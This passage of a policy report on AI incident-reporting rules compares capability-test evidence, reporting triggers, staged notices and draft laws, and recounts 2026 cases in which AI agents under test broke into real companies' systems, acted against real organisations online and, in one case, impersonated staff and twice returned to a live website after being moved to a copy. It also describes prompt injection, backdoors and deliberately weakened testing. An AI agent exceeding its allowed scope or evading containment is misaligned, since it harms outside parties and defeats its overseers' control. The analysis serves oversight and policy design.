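The order differs between dangers. A cyber range, a practice network built for simulated attacks, suits a model that acts by itself. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, so a controlled trial that measures how much the model improves that person's chances of success is more informative than any test of the model alone.

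The UK AI Security Institute's range tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 are an example of evidence near the top of the table. They also show that such evidence may come from a government body. The British government didn't need Anthropic to report what its own institute had measured, although other governments might have needed a report. But results from different ranges are hard to compare. Several of O'Brien and colleagues' interviewees complained that a test built for one company's model often can't be transferred to another's.

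OpenAI's designation of Astra doesn't belong in the table, because it is a conclusion the company drew from evidence. Officials who received it would want to know whether it was based on benchmark scores, tests on a cyber range or something stronger. A report on any capability could state the kind of evidence in one line, which the office could use to decide what to read first.

Real-world evidence is the most convincing kind, but it is the least useful for getting ahead of a threat. The July breach removed any serious doubt about what OpenAI's models could do with their safeguards off, but only after it had harmed Hugging Face.

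### A capability that another model already has

If a developer finds that its new model can do something dangerous that a rival's public model has been doing for six months, officials already know that AI can do it. A report would still show that the ability is spreading, which affects how long a defence has to hold. A single line in a quarterly report would usually be enough.

An exception applies when the new model is easier to misuse. If the developer plans to publish the weights, anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, and no one could control a capability that one company had previously contained. Defenders would need to respond differently, so the new model deserves its own report.

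Moran's bill does not clearly distinguish between these cases. Its weapons clause covers help for people who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities". A developer could argue that a rival's model already gives people those capabilities, so it owes no report, however dangerous its own model is. The exception in the law on toxic chemicals would work better, because it depends on what the agency has already received.

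### A score that rises through better prompting

Suppose a model scores 20% on a cyber test in March. In June, a researcher gives the same, unchanged model better instructions and extra software tools, and it scores 60%. A rule that applied only to new models would not cover this increase, nor would one that dated the capability from the end of training.

Yet the June result may be more informative than the release of a new model. It shows that the March test underestimated this model, and it casts doubt on the results of every other model that passed the same test with the old instructions. O'Brien and colleagues note that tools and techniques added after training can bring out abilities in models well behind the frontier. Their proposal handles such cases better than most laws because it accepts reports from independent researchers, who are often the ones trying new prompts on public models.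 Ortega's definition would also cover the June result if the developer had claimed that the model could not do the task.

Test scores constantly rise a little, and an agency wouldn't want a report for each new ability. The developer could report when a result crosses a level it named in advance, whatever caused the rise. Several of O'Brien and colleagues' experts worried that small gains might accumulate without any one looking alarming. A fixed level guards against this, as it does against failures that slowly become more common.

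### A test that finds nothing

In February 2026 researchers published a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. The trial had 153 participants, used models from mid-2025, and found no significant difference on its main outcome. This result would not trigger an incident report, but officials who heard only about trials that found that AI helped would think AI models were more dangerous than the full evidence suggests.

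How reassuring the result is depends on how large an effect the trial could detect. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the trial. Suppose the researchers divided the participants evenly, with about 76 in each group, and 20% of people succeed without a model. If the model raised that rate to 40%, a trial of this size would detect the difference almost four times in five. It would detect an increase to 30% only about three times in ten.

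An official who saw a 30% chance of a doubling and a 70% chance of no effect should lower the chance of a doubling to about 9% after the null result. If the official had instead given the smaller rise a 30% chance, that estimate should fall only to about 24%. A null result from a trial like this is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one, which might still matter a great deal if many people tried. The result also applies only to mid-2025 models, and later models may be better.

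Null results therefore fit a scheduled report better than an incident report. The developer would list the tests it ran, the number of participants or attempts, the model version and the outcome. O'Brien and colleagues similarly ask for a full account of the evaluations a developer has run on a model and their results.

### False alarms

Tests will sometimes flag harmless models. If dangerous models are rare, most flags may be false even when the test is fairly good. Suppose 1 model in 20 has a dangerous capability, and a quick test catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 190 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have only a 19% chance of being dangerous.

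Governments could require strong evidence before anybody has to report. That would reduce false alarms, but a controlled trial can take many months, which would use up much of the early warning that makes capability reports valuable. Governments could instead accept early reports and test again. Suppose government evaluators ran a more careful test on each flagged model, which also caught 90% of dangerous models but flagged only 5% of harmless ones. A model that failed both tests would have about an 81% chance of being dangerous. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if both relied on similar questions.

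Early reporting is the better choice if an agency can do the second test. If it can't, early reporting is doubtful, because officials would receive many warnings, most of them wrong, and couldn't tell which to believe. They might overreact to one or learn to ignore them all. Leaks would make a false alarm worse, because news that a model may be good at something dangerous encourages people to try using it for that.

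### The incentive not to look

If discovering a reportable capability brings paperwork, questions from officials and perhaps a delayed release, some developers will test less. Moran's bill applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred, but it doesn't itself require testing. A company that never tested its model's biology skills could therefore truthfully say that it knew of no reportable capability in biology.

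Developers would still have some reasons to test for dangerous capabilities if they had to report the results. They benefit commercially from measuring what their models can do, and O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities before release. The commercial incentive is stronger for cyber, where customers pay for models that find flaws in their software, than for biological weapons, where a worrying result only creates problems for the developer. Moran's bill also limits the use of reports against the companies that file them, which makes testing less risky for those companies.

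A stronger response would make testing compulsory. Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill that would require large developers to test for serious risks and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. The evaluators themselves would have to report imminent risks to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which stresses that the draft is early. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would go further. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access before release to look for capabilities that might enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

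A developer that wanted a low score on a compulsory test could use clumsy prompts, withhold useful tools or stop early, and the result would look like a genuine finding that the model lacked the capability. Reviews by the NSA or by outside evaluators would catch some of this. The scheduled list of tests would help catch the rest, because an expert reading it could see that a company had tried ten prompts where its rivals tried thousands, or had run no biology tests.

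## Failures of safety and security measures

Arnold and Llerena would also require developers to report information that demonstrates a failure of safety or security. A drafter can make this requirement fairly concrete by basing it on whether a safeguard failed, regardless of the damage. Whether a failure harms anyone depends partly on luck, but developers set up safeguards for particular purposes, and their engineers can often tell within days whether one worked.

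Five kinds of measure matter most, and each can fail without harming anyone.

| Measure | Purpose | A harmless failure |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Keeps agents inside a test environment | An agent reaches the internet, reads a news page and goes no further |
| Monitoring | Shows staff what agents are doing | An alarm program stops working for a week before anyone notices |
| Access control | Limits which systems a person or agent can use | An agent logs in to a company server with a password it found |
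| Protection of weights | Prevents outsiders from copying the model | A thief copies the weights and never runs them |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Keeps users from getting help with serious crimes | A user gets advice on making a weapon and does nothing with it |

As described, none of these events would be reportable in California, even though each would show that a safeguard was weaker than the developer believed.

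A measure the developer switched off on purpose has not failed. Developers often disable a model's safety filters to see what it can do, and rely on containment or monitoring instead. A reporting trigger should therefore refer to the measures the developer was relying on at the time.

### The federal definitions

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published definitions that start from the compromised measure: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the NSA, and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, so the full name of the event is an "SI control incident". Such an event has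 three features:

- One or more agents took **significant** actions.
- The actions were **uninstructed**, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take them.
- The actions **compromised** policies, controls or security measures that the operator had imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight. These can be explicit or implicit.

The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the organisation.

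A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The agencies add that near misses may reveal weaknesses in the measures meant to prevent, detect or respond to incidents.

Safety specialists normally use "near miss" for an event that almost caused harm, but the federal agencies use it for an earlier point in the chain of events, when something almost caused a loss of control. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service before the Hugging Face breach was a near miss in the usual sense, but it looks like a full control incident under the federal definition. A federal near miss would be something like staff mistakenly leaving a test machine connected to the internet while agents ran on it but never used the connection.

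A legislature could therefore copy the federal definition of an incident, leave out near misses, and still receive reports of many events that most people would call near misses.

In other respects the definition of a control incident is narrower than Arnold and Llerena's category, because it requires an agent to have acted without instructions. It therefore excludes some failures of safety or security that officials would learn from. A person who steals a model's weights commits an ordinary cybersecurity offence, and a model that helps a user with a weapon has done what the user asked. If an alarm program fails but no agent misbehaves, the event is at most a near miss.

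The word "significant" also needs a clearer definition. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scale for the future. Until one exists, two developers could disagree in good faith about whether the same event is significant.

### When someone else gives the instructions

The agencies contrast the definition with the older idea of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The AI system is the source of a control incident, so an agent that breaks into another company's network causes both at once. But an agent can also cause a control incident without breaking into a computer, for example by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making a payment without authority.

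Prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same reasoning to an intentionally backdoored model, which somebody has secretly prepared to misbehave.

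The exclusion makes sense because, as Hoefer argues, a model being tricked is a very different event from a model crossing a boundary unprompted, even though the two may produce similar headlines. They require different fixes, and an official who wants to know whether models tend to exceed their instructions will learn little from a case in which an attacker supplied new ones.

But the exclusion causes problems for a reporting rule. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security executive, calls it a blind spot. A company whose data an agent has deleted may not much care who gave the order, and the developer may not know who did on the day of an alert. Its staff might need weeks to determine whether thousands of pages of text contained a hidden instruction.

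Companies also tend to take advantage of exemptions like this. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), when some states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Developers would have a similar loophole if they could avoid reporting an incident by pointing to a possible injection.

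A simple answer is to require a report when a measure fails and to record the cause separately, as the agent's own action, an attacker's instruction or not yet known. Analysts could sort the cases later. NIST seems to be moving towards covering both kinds of incident in related documents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a new edition of its main incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

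### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The incidents that became known in the summer of 2026 are a fair test of these definitions. Anthropic's happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations. The models had to find a piece of hidden data on what they were told was a simulated network. UK government testers had a separate incident in late July.

| Incident | Measure that failed | Harm | Time before detection | Who disclosed it |
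|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | Containment | Models took credentials and reached private data; 15 outside systems ran a malicious package | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, a fourth organisation | Containment | Unauthorised access | About seven months | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Limits on what agents could do online | None found | Up to three days | The institute |

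In security tests, Anthropic's prompts stated that the models had no internet access. According to Anthropic's public disclosure, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), a configuration error had left the machines online without Anthropic or Irregular knowing. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

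A legal defence that those actions were instructed would be weak. The operator had told the model to attack a company of that name, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look, but the exercise was premised on a simulation and the federal definition includes implicit policies. NIST, NSA and CISA also give the exploitation of a "misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of what a control incident might involve.

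In another case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application on the internet. It then worked out that the system was real and not part of the exercise, and it stopped. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that no model in the other incidents disclosed that day both recognised a real system and ended its attack. This was a control incident because the model had already got in, though some people would call it a near miss because the model stopped. An official would want to know about both the break-in and the decision to stop.

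A person usually knows about an injury, but a company may not know that somebody has copied its passwords. This weakens one of the better arguments for harm triggers, that outsiders can check harm for themselves. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July but did not notify the organisations its models had hacked until 27 July, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says Its AI Models Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, which relays Reuters. Two of them reportedly had not known that anything had happened.

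Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to read about 141,000 test runs, also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review in a first scan, and found nothing else as serious. The January case might have stayed hidden for longer if METR had not needed the transcripts.

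### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. From 25 to 28 July, its agents engaged in "sustained, unsanctioned activity" against real people and organisations, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). The institute had run two cyber challenges 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

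No containment failed here. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. On a strict reading, then, no measure failed, but the assumption that the agents would keep their attacks inside the exercise proved wrong.

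The federal definition covers unwritten restrictions through the word "implicit". That works in voluntary guidance but would be awkward in a law with penalties, since a company can't easily check its conduct against an unwritten rule. A remedy could build on what the agencies already ask of operators, which is to give agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and restrictions. If a statute required operators to write down the scope before each test, developers and regulators could compare the agent's actions with that document, much as sponsors of drug trials compare adverse reactions with the investigator's brochure.

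Monitoring worked, though not immediately. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity, according to Cyber Daily, and published its account a week later, on 4 August. The attempts failed. In one, a software maintainer rejected code submitted by an agent.

The UK AISI's agents went out of bounds in about 8% of runs. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. These rates aren't comparable as a measure of how the models behave, because AISI counted attempts, gave every agent internet access and used only two challenges.

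### Delays at other developers

Google, Meta and OpenAI have had to report similar incidents. Between July and October, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar, which puts the true number at more than 80. About half affected outside parties, including the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after that breach. Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

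The author works for a security company and the larger figure is his own tally, so it is best treated as an estimate. The intervals are harder to dismiss, but they measure different things. OpenAI's 84 days ended when it told the victim's government, while Google's four months ended when it confirmed the breach. Neither interval shows how long the developer knew and said nothing. A report would need separate dates for the event, its discovery and the first notice to anyone affected.

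### GovAI's case for a wider scope

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance think tank GovAI in September 2026, recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

Over the summer, limited, voluntary inquiries into some of the incidents produced concrete lessons about how to build safer systems. But the public heard of these incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves. GovAI infers from this that the current rules have important gaps, and that future incidents could reveal serious failures without triggering any report.

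The inference holds for California, but less clearly for Europe, where GovAI says OpenAI did notify the authorities about the Hugging Face breach. The complaint there is that EU rules do not require an independent investigation after a notice, or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The two recommendations on scope would each do little without the other. A law that covered near misses only for publicly released models would miss most of the summer's incidents, because they happened in tests, where operators had turned off the filters that protect the public. A law that covered tests and internal use but kept the injury condition would also miss incidents. California's law already comes close to this, since its categories for stolen weights and loss of control apply whether or not a model is public, and the state received no report of the July breach under it.

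Some researchers think a focus on frontier developers is too narrow. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, were more worried by a demonstration in June, when University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A requirement to report failed safety measures would help little here, because a person who downloads a model and runs it at home may have no containment or monitoring to fail. Reports of such cases would probably need to come from victims and security researchers.

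### Should near misses stay voluntary?

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with GovAI and would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It fears that a broad legal duty to report would discourage this sharing, which it describes as mutual and dependent on trust, whereas an incident report goes only from a company to an authority.

Experience in other industries partly supports this view. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries and found that near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, while mandatory reporting generally applies to severe harm. The American aviation scheme, which NASA runs, has received more than two million reports since 1975.

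The aviation reporting programme has been hard to copy. When the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave like airlines, because they compete harder and have been reluctant to share technical details. Many of the aviation reports also come from individual pilots and mechanics rather than airlines, so the number of reports is weak evidence of what a company would volunteer.

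The volume of reports is a more serious objection to a mandatory rule. By one estimate in Wei and Heim, near misses in health care may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, the roughly 15 AI incidents disclosed between July and October that reached outsiders would imply up to 4,500 near misses in four months. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, partly because there is no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Still, an agency would have trouble reading even a fraction of that many reports.

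How well voluntary sharing worked in 2026 is open to interpretation. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found without any legal duty to search, which counts in the Forum's favor. But it began the search in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, although both companies were already party to the Forum's sharing agreement. If OpenAI shared its near misses from May and June with other members, those reports did not prompt the search that found Anthropic's break-ins.

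Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October case in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. After Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, they twice got back to the real one. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations voluntarily published full accounts.

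Neely thinks they were honest because they were certain the other side would publish. That seems right, and it means the method works only if the other side knows about the incident. Epoch knew about the agents, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not. A developer that keeps quiet about such a victim runs little risk of being contradicted. If a failure stays inside the developer's own network, there is no other side to contradict it.

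Much of the disagreement comes from using "near miss" for two kinds of event. The Forum's case is strong for near misses in the federal sense, such as a wrong setting that no agent exploited. There may be thousands of these, officials would learn very little from most of them, and engineers at other companies can make better use of them. The case is much weaker for events in which an agent crossed a limit but hurt nobody. These are rarer, easier to recognise, and better evidence of whether the developer's safeguards work.

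The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the federal guidance asks organisations to share information on both control incidents and near misses voluntarily, while meeting any legal duties they already have. A legislature could make reporting mandatory for control incidents and keep it voluntary for near misses.

### The cost of finding a failure

As with dangerous capabilities, a reporting duty can discourage developers from looking for failures. Suppose a search of old transcripts costs a developer 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a failure, which would lead to a repair worth 10. The search returns 2 on average, so the developer runs it. If each finding must also be reported, at a cost of 6 in staff time, legal advice and bad publicity, a finding is worth only 4 and the search returns 0.8 on average. A developer that considers only its own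 costs will not run it.

The result changes if a report costs 1 instead of 6, because the search then returns 1.8 and is worth running again. It also changes if there is an even chance that an outsider would otherwise expose the failure, at an extra cost of 4 to the developer. Finding the failure first then saves another 2 on average, so the search returns 1.2 even when a report costs 6. A reporting duty therefore works better when victims check their own logs and outside evaluators have access to transcripts, even if neither group ever files a report.

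Like the drug rule, a statute can also require the search, in this case by making developers review a sample of their test transcripts. This only helps if the transcripts still exist, which is one reason GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must keep. Automated searches will also miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

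Mandatory reporting could discourage developers from looking for failures, which is a reason to keep the burden of reporting low and to require developers to look. This risk would be a stronger reason not to mandate reporting if developers were already finding their failures promptly.

### Where a failure becomes an ordinary bug

Every software company has wrong settings, expired passwords and alarms that don't go off. Most of these faults are of no use to an agency, and Wei and Heim warn that reports of product complaints can overwhelm a safety system. But the break-ins by Anthropic's models began with what looks like an ordinary bug, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner.

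If the law does not distinguish ordinary bugs from reportable safety failures, companies will decide for themselves. American car makers once had to hand over documents about safety defects, but the rules were unclear about which documents counted. Wei and Heim recount that manufacturers under investigation denied that the problems were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

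The obvious test for whether a failure should be reported is whether it is material. Materiality is better judged by what the failed measure was meant to contain than by the failure's consequences, which are the usual measure but would make reporting depend on harm again. For example, an open internet connection on a test machine is a minor fault if the machine runs a spelling checker, but a major one if it runs a model that was trained to break into networks and has its safety filters off.

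Whether a failure should be reported could also depend on how many safeguards still work. Suppose three barriers separate an agent from outside systems, and each stops 90% of escape attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. With one barrier broken, one in 100 succeeds, and with two broken, one in ten. A rule could require a report when a failure leaves at most one working barrier between a highly capable agent and outside systems. Engineers can count barriers more easily than estimate catastrophic risk. But the count may make a system look safer than it is, because an agent skilled enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the next.

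A rule that covers recurring failures catches problems that a materiality threshold misses. One lapse in a log is trivial, but the same lapse every month suggests that nobody is fixing it. It is hard to decide what counts as the same failure, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists this as an unsettled question. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in environments from one partner, where machines meant to be offline were left open to the internet. The company could describe this as one continuing error that never recurred, as four incidents, or as more than six affected runs.

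A workable rule would treat failures of the same measure as repeats, whatever their causes. If containment failed twice within a year in the same developer's tests, the second failure would be reportable even if the two had different technical explanations and neither was serious alone. Under such a rule, the April break-in would have counted as a repeat of January's. Anthropic discovered the April break-in in July and the January one in August, so the rule would also have to go by the dates on which the failures happened, and the reporting deadline would have to start when the developer had discovered both.

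## Brief notices and full reports

A reporting requirement covering unexpected events, new capabilities and failed safeguards would produce far more reports than today's laws do. Arnold and Llerena would keep the work manageable by asking for very little in most reports. A brief notice needs only a date and a summary, while a full report, with evidence, causes and corrective steps, could take a developer's engineers weeks. A law can therefore require notices about a wide range of events and full reports about a much narrower range. The American state laws require only brief notices about a narrow range of events, so officials get few reports and learn little from each.

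### The arithmetic of two tiers

Here, an event matters if knowing about it would lead officials to act differently. On the day of an alert, nobody can be sure whether the event matters. In this invented example, a notice about an event that matters is worth 100 units to the public, and writing and reading any notice takes effort worth 5 units. A full report is worth another 900 units if the event matters, and takes effort worth another 200 units either way.

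A report is worth requiring when the chance that the event matters, multiplied by the report's value, exceeds its cost:

- Notice: 5 ÷ 100 = 5%
- Full report, once there is a notice: 200 ÷ 900 ≈ 22%

For an event with a 10% chance of mattering, a notice has an average benefit of 10 and a cost of 5. Adding a full report would increase the average benefit by 90 and the cost by 200, so officials should take only the notice.

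If the law allowed only the complete package, the burden would be 205 and the benefit 1,000 if the event mattered, so reporting would be justified only for events with at least a 20.5% chance of mattering. A sensible legislature would then set a high trigger, and officials would not hear about events with a chance between 5% and 20.5%. This is a respectable argument for a high trigger in a law that requires full reports, but it doesn't apply to SB 53, which requires only a notice.

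Notices also help in choosing which events deserve a full report. Suppose 100 events each have a 10% chance of mattering, and 10 turn out to matter.

| What the law requires | Value | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports on all 100 | 10,000 | 20,500 | −10,500 |
| Notices on all 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Notices on all, then 20 full reports that officials choose well (8 matter) | 8,200 | 4,500 | 3,700 |
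| Notices on all, then 20 full reports that officials choose at random (2 matter) | 2,800 | 4,500 | −1,700 |

Most of the benefit comes from choosing the right incidents for full reports, and officials can do that only if the brief notices contain enough detail. A notice stating only that an agent took an unintended action and that the developer has fixed the cause would be easy to write but nearly useless.

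Notices also have to stay inexpensive. If each one went through several rounds of legal review and cost 30 instead of 5, a notice alone would be worthwhile only above a 30% chance. The notice and full report together would be worthwhile above 23%, so a notice alone would never be the best choice, and the two tiers would become one.

### Deadlines and contents compared

| Rule | Deadlines and contents | Status in November 2026 |
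|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Date, reasons the event qualifies, short summary, whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours. Little more than the date and a short summary | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Events, harm, model involved and response so far, followed by updates and a final report | Voluntary; OpenAI and others have signed |
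| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Secretary must issue guidelines within 180 days | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours. Date, reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use; regulations may add more | Before the House |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators have 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Private draft, under revision |

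The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Arnold and Llerena's pairing of a wide trigger with a light report. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident, as the state laws do, but three require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it. Its loss-of-control category requires no evidence of catastrophic risk, which was the hardest element to establish under SB 53 in July. A developer could still argue that an agent was never out of control when it left its sandbox for ten minutes, so the term needs a definition.

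The bill's weakness is that it gives officials no power to demand documents or compel answers after a notice arrives, so a worrying notice might lead only to a request for more information. Arnold and Llerena consider investigative powers necessary because officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, is harder to judge on reporting. According to Baker Botts, it adopts the ideas in Anthropic's June framework, which would apply only to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Its best-known threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, determines when the government may block a model, not when incidents must be reported.

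The draft's 72-hour deadline applies to outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Reuters and Politico, says the deadline runs from the completion of their assessment. On that wording, an evaluator who found an imminent risk in the first week of a two-month review could wait until the end to report it. Starting the 72 hours when the evaluator finds the risk would fix this.

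Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits the draft for its handling of containment failures but considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. If Congress enacted either one, the federal trigger would largely replace the state triggers, so a narrow federal definition could give officials fewer reports than an improved state law would. The override in Anthropic's version may change, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

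California may move first. Its November recommendations would shorten SB 53's deadline to 48 hours, and the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes them as extending disclosure to loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face breach. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters that he would work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. Developers can realistically send a brief notice within 48 hours, but if "full" means a detailed report by then, they will have to send guesses.

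In the July events, the length of the deadline mattered less than whether the breach had to be reported at all. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. Had the breach been reportable, the notice would have been due on 22 July under a 48-hour rule, 23 July under a 72-hour rule, and 4 August under SB 53. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates.

The takeover of OpenAI's internal service is a better test. Responders found it on 5 July. A 48-hour notice would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations, and a 72-hour notice on 8 July, the day the agents got out again. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July. An official notified on 7 July would hardly have had time to intervene, but a manager who had to describe the takeover to a government that day might have thought harder about restarting the evaluations.

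### Notice, update and final report

The EU Code of Practice has the most developed version of staged reporting. Its first deadline depends on the type of incident:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The later reports add an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the developer has found, including near misses. If several similar incidents occur, the developer may cover them in the reports on the first one.

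The deadline for reporting a death is twice as long as the one for a network breach, probably because a breach may still be spreading and other organisations can protect themselves if they hear about it. The deadline therefore depends on how much a quick warning could help rather than on how bad the harm is.

Arnold and Llerena favour staging mainly because it lets engineers contain the incident before they write about it. They think only a small number of severe events need a rapid response from the authorities, and that the timetable may be more relaxed even for events like the Hugging Face breach.

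Staging also makes reports more accurate. The early explanation of the July breach was that the agents were stealing test answers, but METR's August findings changed it. A detailed report due within three days would probably have contained the early explanation. Developers should be able to correct a notice without penalty, and the law should let them write "not yet known" under cause.

In a staged system where the final report is due only after the developer resolves the incident, a company could avoid filing it by never declaring the incident resolved. The Code's updates every four weeks make this tedious but still possible. A fixed outer limit for the final report, such as six months from the first notice, would be simple to add.

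### What a full report on the July breach should answer

Arnold and Llerena list the questions they wanted OpenAI to answer. The questions fall into three groups, and a staged system could collect the answers at different times.

To judge how worrying the event was, officials would need to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the models and their safeguards differed from the public versions, and how much effort it took to stop the agents. The developer can describe the safeguards in its first notice, but the effect of the incentives takes longer to establish. In July, investigators spent weeks reading transcripts to work it out.

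**How well did the company handle it?** This question covers how OpenAI detected the breach, how long detection and containment took, how soon it told those affected, whether the test environment was secure enough, and whether similar earlier incidents should have warned the company. The dates belong in the notice. The question about earlier incidents belongs in the full report because answering it requires searching the company's records.

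A developer should say in its first notice whether any harm is continuing. In a full report, it should also explain when and how it plans to resume testing, what new safeguards it will use, and what it still doesn't understand about the models involved.

OpenAI's August report and METR's investigation answered many of these questions, though no law required them. The answers are weaker on the company's own decisions. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that a test run could continue after an alert. A full report should explain what those staff knew, what authority they had to stop the run, and whether anyone senior reviewed their advice. It should also cover the internal investigation and the repairs, for which the public still relies mostly on OpenAI's own account.

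A regulator could also ask which other developers use the same software or test design, a question that isn't on Arnold and Llerena's list. OpenAI might not know, but an answer would help the agency decide whom to warn.

### Moving an event up a tier

Once notices arrive, someone has to sort them by urgency, a process called triage, and decide which events need a full report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* report, by Singer and colleagues, lists triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. California would do well to settle its method before many notices arrive, because otherwise each request for a full report will look like an accusation against the company that receives it.

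The most useful test of such a method so far comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wanted to know when an incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than a full report to one government, but the steps carry over. Assessors work through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident outside the system's scope, as military uses may be?
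3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy a model's weights out, or did a developer lose control of a model?
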